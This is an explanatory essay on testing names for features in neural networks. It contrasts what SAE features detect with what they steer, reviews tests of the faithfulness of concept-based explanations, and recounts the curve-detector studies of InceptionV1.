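Interpretability researchers often word their conclusions more strongly than their tests allow. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half the claims as going beyond what the method had established. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

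### When detecting and steering disagree

The name "sarcasm" could lead to two predictions about what happens when a researcher strengthens the state it describes. If the state represents the user being sarcastic, strengthening it should make the model misread a sincere remark as sarcastic, and perhaps apologise. If the state makes the model itself sarcastic, strengthening it should produce a sarcastic reply. A researcher who only looked for sarcasm in the replies might wrongly reject a state that detects sarcasm in the user.

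An SAE feature can detect one thing and produce another because its encoder and decoder have separate weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting part and the decoder as the generating part. Training adjusts the two together, but nothing forces them to match.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Google's Gemma 2 models. They listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature and measured how much this promoted a token from the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

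One feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. When the researchers strengthened it a lot, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they strengthened it by a suitable amount, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features rarely scored high on both measures. Those that detected something in the input were mostly in the first half of the layers, and those that influenced the output were mostly in the last third.

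The input score underrates features that detect something other than a word. A feature that fired on all sarcasm would score badly, because no list of 20 tokens covers sarcasm. The output score has proved useful for choosing features to steer with, although the paper's headline improvement of two to three times overstates how much this selection helps. On a steering benchmark, the selected features scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in earlier work. But Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without any selection, so part of the gain came from other differences in their setup.

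A feature's effects can also reveal a concept that is hard to see from its activations. *FADE* (2025) describes a Gemma feature that promotes words related to "trouble", and notes that even people who inspect a feature's activations by hand sometimes miss the underlying concept.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about real ones. A linear probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, and one SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Yet strengthening that feature by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often. The direction that did produce refusals detected invented names only weakly.

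The label "invented name" may be too narrow for what the model detects. One component also distinguished obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so "unfamiliar name" fits that component better.

A single direction can also both detect a behaviour and control it. When Galeone and colleagues asked the same model for data in a format called JSON, it always wrapped the answer in extra formatting marks. One direction detected this habit and stopped it in every test, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The comparison matters because a large enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour.

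A small calculation shows why the best detector may be a poor way to steer. Suppose that two numbers describe a model's activations:

*a* = *s* + *e*  and  *b* = *e*

Here *s* is +1 for sarcastic text and −1 for sincere text, and *e* is the text's emotional intensity, which varies widely and is unrelated to sarcasm. The best probe computes *a* − *b*, which equals *s*, but sarcastic and sincere texts differ on average only in *a*. To make later layers process a sincere text as sarcastic, a researcher should add 2 to *a* and leave *b* unchanged. Pushing along the probe's direction would also lower *b*, which changes the text's apparent intensity.

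Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this explanation on three language models. They constructed a range of directions, from one that corrects for unrelated variation, like *a* − *b*, to the plain difference between the two averages. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each push until it had the same side effect on the model's predictions for neutral text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the averages than the best probe was. They computed their directions from a formula, so the exact result may not hold for probes trained in the usual way.

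The same steering can also have very different effects on different inputs. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions the models had answered wrongly. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model had rarely repeated its wrong answer across several attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had repeated the same wrong answer at least four times out of five. An intervention test on only one kind of question would therefore be misleading.

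If a name only describes what a state detects, a failed intervention does not refute it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering changed the output probability by 0.77 for continents in a Llama model, but typically by less than 0.01 for concepts related to odd and even numbers. The paper suggests that a model can encode a concept in a form that doesn't line up with the last step, which turns activations into words.

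Detection and steering still often go together. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) found that directions useful for detecting a concept could also steer it, but calls the reason an open question. A researcher should therefore test both roles and name them separately. *From Input to Output* describes what activates a feature, with explicit exclusions, and separately describes what the feature promotes. For the invented feature, these descriptions might be "sarcastic praise, but not polite lies" and "apologies". A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports a connection between the two.

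### Explanations that do not match the computation

Natural language autoencoders describe an internal state in words, and a second network tries to rebuild the state from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the second network only needs enough information to identify the state, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Successful rebuilding therefore doesn't show that the description is a correct account of what the state does.

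A common kind of explanation for an image model's answer lists a few concepts and how much each one matters. An explanation of the answer "horse" might give most weight to a mane and some to hooves. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested whether such explanations could reproduce the model's output. For each possible answer, they multiplied every concept's activation by its stated importance, added up the results, and compared the total with the model's score for that answer.

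They first checked the test on an explanation that matched the model exactly. When they replaced its importance values with random ones, an earlier measure still gave it a perfect score, because that measure didn't use those values. Their own calculation still matched the model's top answer 97.5% of the time, but it assigned about 86% of the probability to the wrong answers.

They then compared seven explanation methods on a network that classifies objects. The best, an SAE, matched the model's top answer 99.2% of the time but misplaced about 20% of the probability. Another method, CRAFT, matched it 90.6% of the time and misplaced about 88%. An explanation can therefore reproduce the model's top answer while misrepresenting how strongly the model favoured it.

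Kumar and Ahuja's test applies only to a network's final layer, and it doesn't check names, so relabelling the "mane" concept as "tail" wouldn't change the score. They also warn against judging explanations by deleting concepts. Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind, disturb other concepts, or produce activations the network would never normally have. In the sarcasm test, copying activations from a matched sincere remark would be a useful second check, though mixing activations from two inputs can also produce an unnatural result.

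### Ten neurons that detect curves

The best example of a well-tested name, "curve detector", is older than most of this work. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI studied ten neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, each at a different angle. They separated several claims that the name could imply. The neurons might respond to curves themselves or to something that accompanies curves. They might respond to many sorts of curve or only a few, and they might also have an unrelated second function.

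Many of the pictures that most activated one neuron showed clocks, so "clock" was an obvious alternative name. The researchers traced the activation back through the previous layer and found that the clocks' curved edges caused it. They also generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and always got curves.

Another rival explanation was that the neurons fired for any shape at the right angle. To test this, the researchers drew artificial corners and gradually rounded them. The neurons fired more strongly as the corners became rounder. Simple drawings of curves could push activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. When a natural image was rotated, one neuron gradually stopped firing while the neuron for the next angle started.

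Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Strong activations nearly always came from curves, but weak ones were far more common and came from a wider mix of images. When activations were weighted by size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and their visualisations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. A second person sorting the same images would have made this explanation more convincing, because it is easy to excuse any misfire as a curve too faint to see.

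The most demanding test was to rebuild the detector. *Curve Circuits* (2021) did this by setting a network's weights by hand, following its account of how the neurons worked. The hand-built neurons responded approximately like the originals across a range of sizes and angles. This is good evidence for the account, because a wrong one would probably have produced a different pattern.

These tests have different weaknesses, so a single confounder is unlikely to explain all the results. Even so, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in a companion essay, *Zoom In*, that the neurons might have some rare second trigger. The researchers also had to rename a neuron in a later layer that looked like another curve detector but responded oddly at two other angles. Its top images showed cups and pans seen from an angle, so they decided "tilted 3D circle" was a better description.

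The work took months, although the researchers had expected a week. Nobody could do the same for each of an SAE's 16,384 features. Testing single neurons can also miss concepts that several neurons share. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied SAEs to the same network and found that some neurons with no clear meaning of their own contribute to features that have one.

### If rival names never run out

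No finite set of tests can exclude every rival name, because a sceptic can always invent another, such as "sarcastic praise, except in messages about lighthouses". Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that evidence narrows the possibilities to a group of hypotheses that the tests so far cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised.

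The researcher can still say that "sarcastic praise" predicted the feature's behaviour better than the listed rivals did on the inputs she tested. If the feature fires on none of 100 polite lies, it could still fire on as many as about 3% of them in general, at the 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to polite lies like the ones she collected. The lighthouse exception is worth testing only if something about the training data or the feature's weights makes it plausible. Forum slang is worth testing because most of the sarcasm in the training data may come from forums.

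How much testing a name needs depends on what it will be used for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different precision. Sorting inputs into two classes only requires that a line can separate them. Steering may only need the right group of directions, but editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual parts.

A rough name is often good enough for exploring a model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, calls its labels "brief interpretability anchors" that help readers follow its tables, and says they are not definitive names. A wrong label of this kind may waste a researcher's time, but further experiments can correct it.

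A wrong name does more harm when software acts on it. Suppose a customer service department receives a million messages a day and uses the sarcasm feature to find unhappy customers. If one message in 1,000 is a sincere remark containing a stock phrase, and the feature fires on all of them, it will produce 1,000 false alarms a day, even though a test on 200 random messages would probably have revealed none. The department could tolerate these errors if they only led an employee to read a cheerful message sooner, but not if the software closed a customer's account each time the feature fired.
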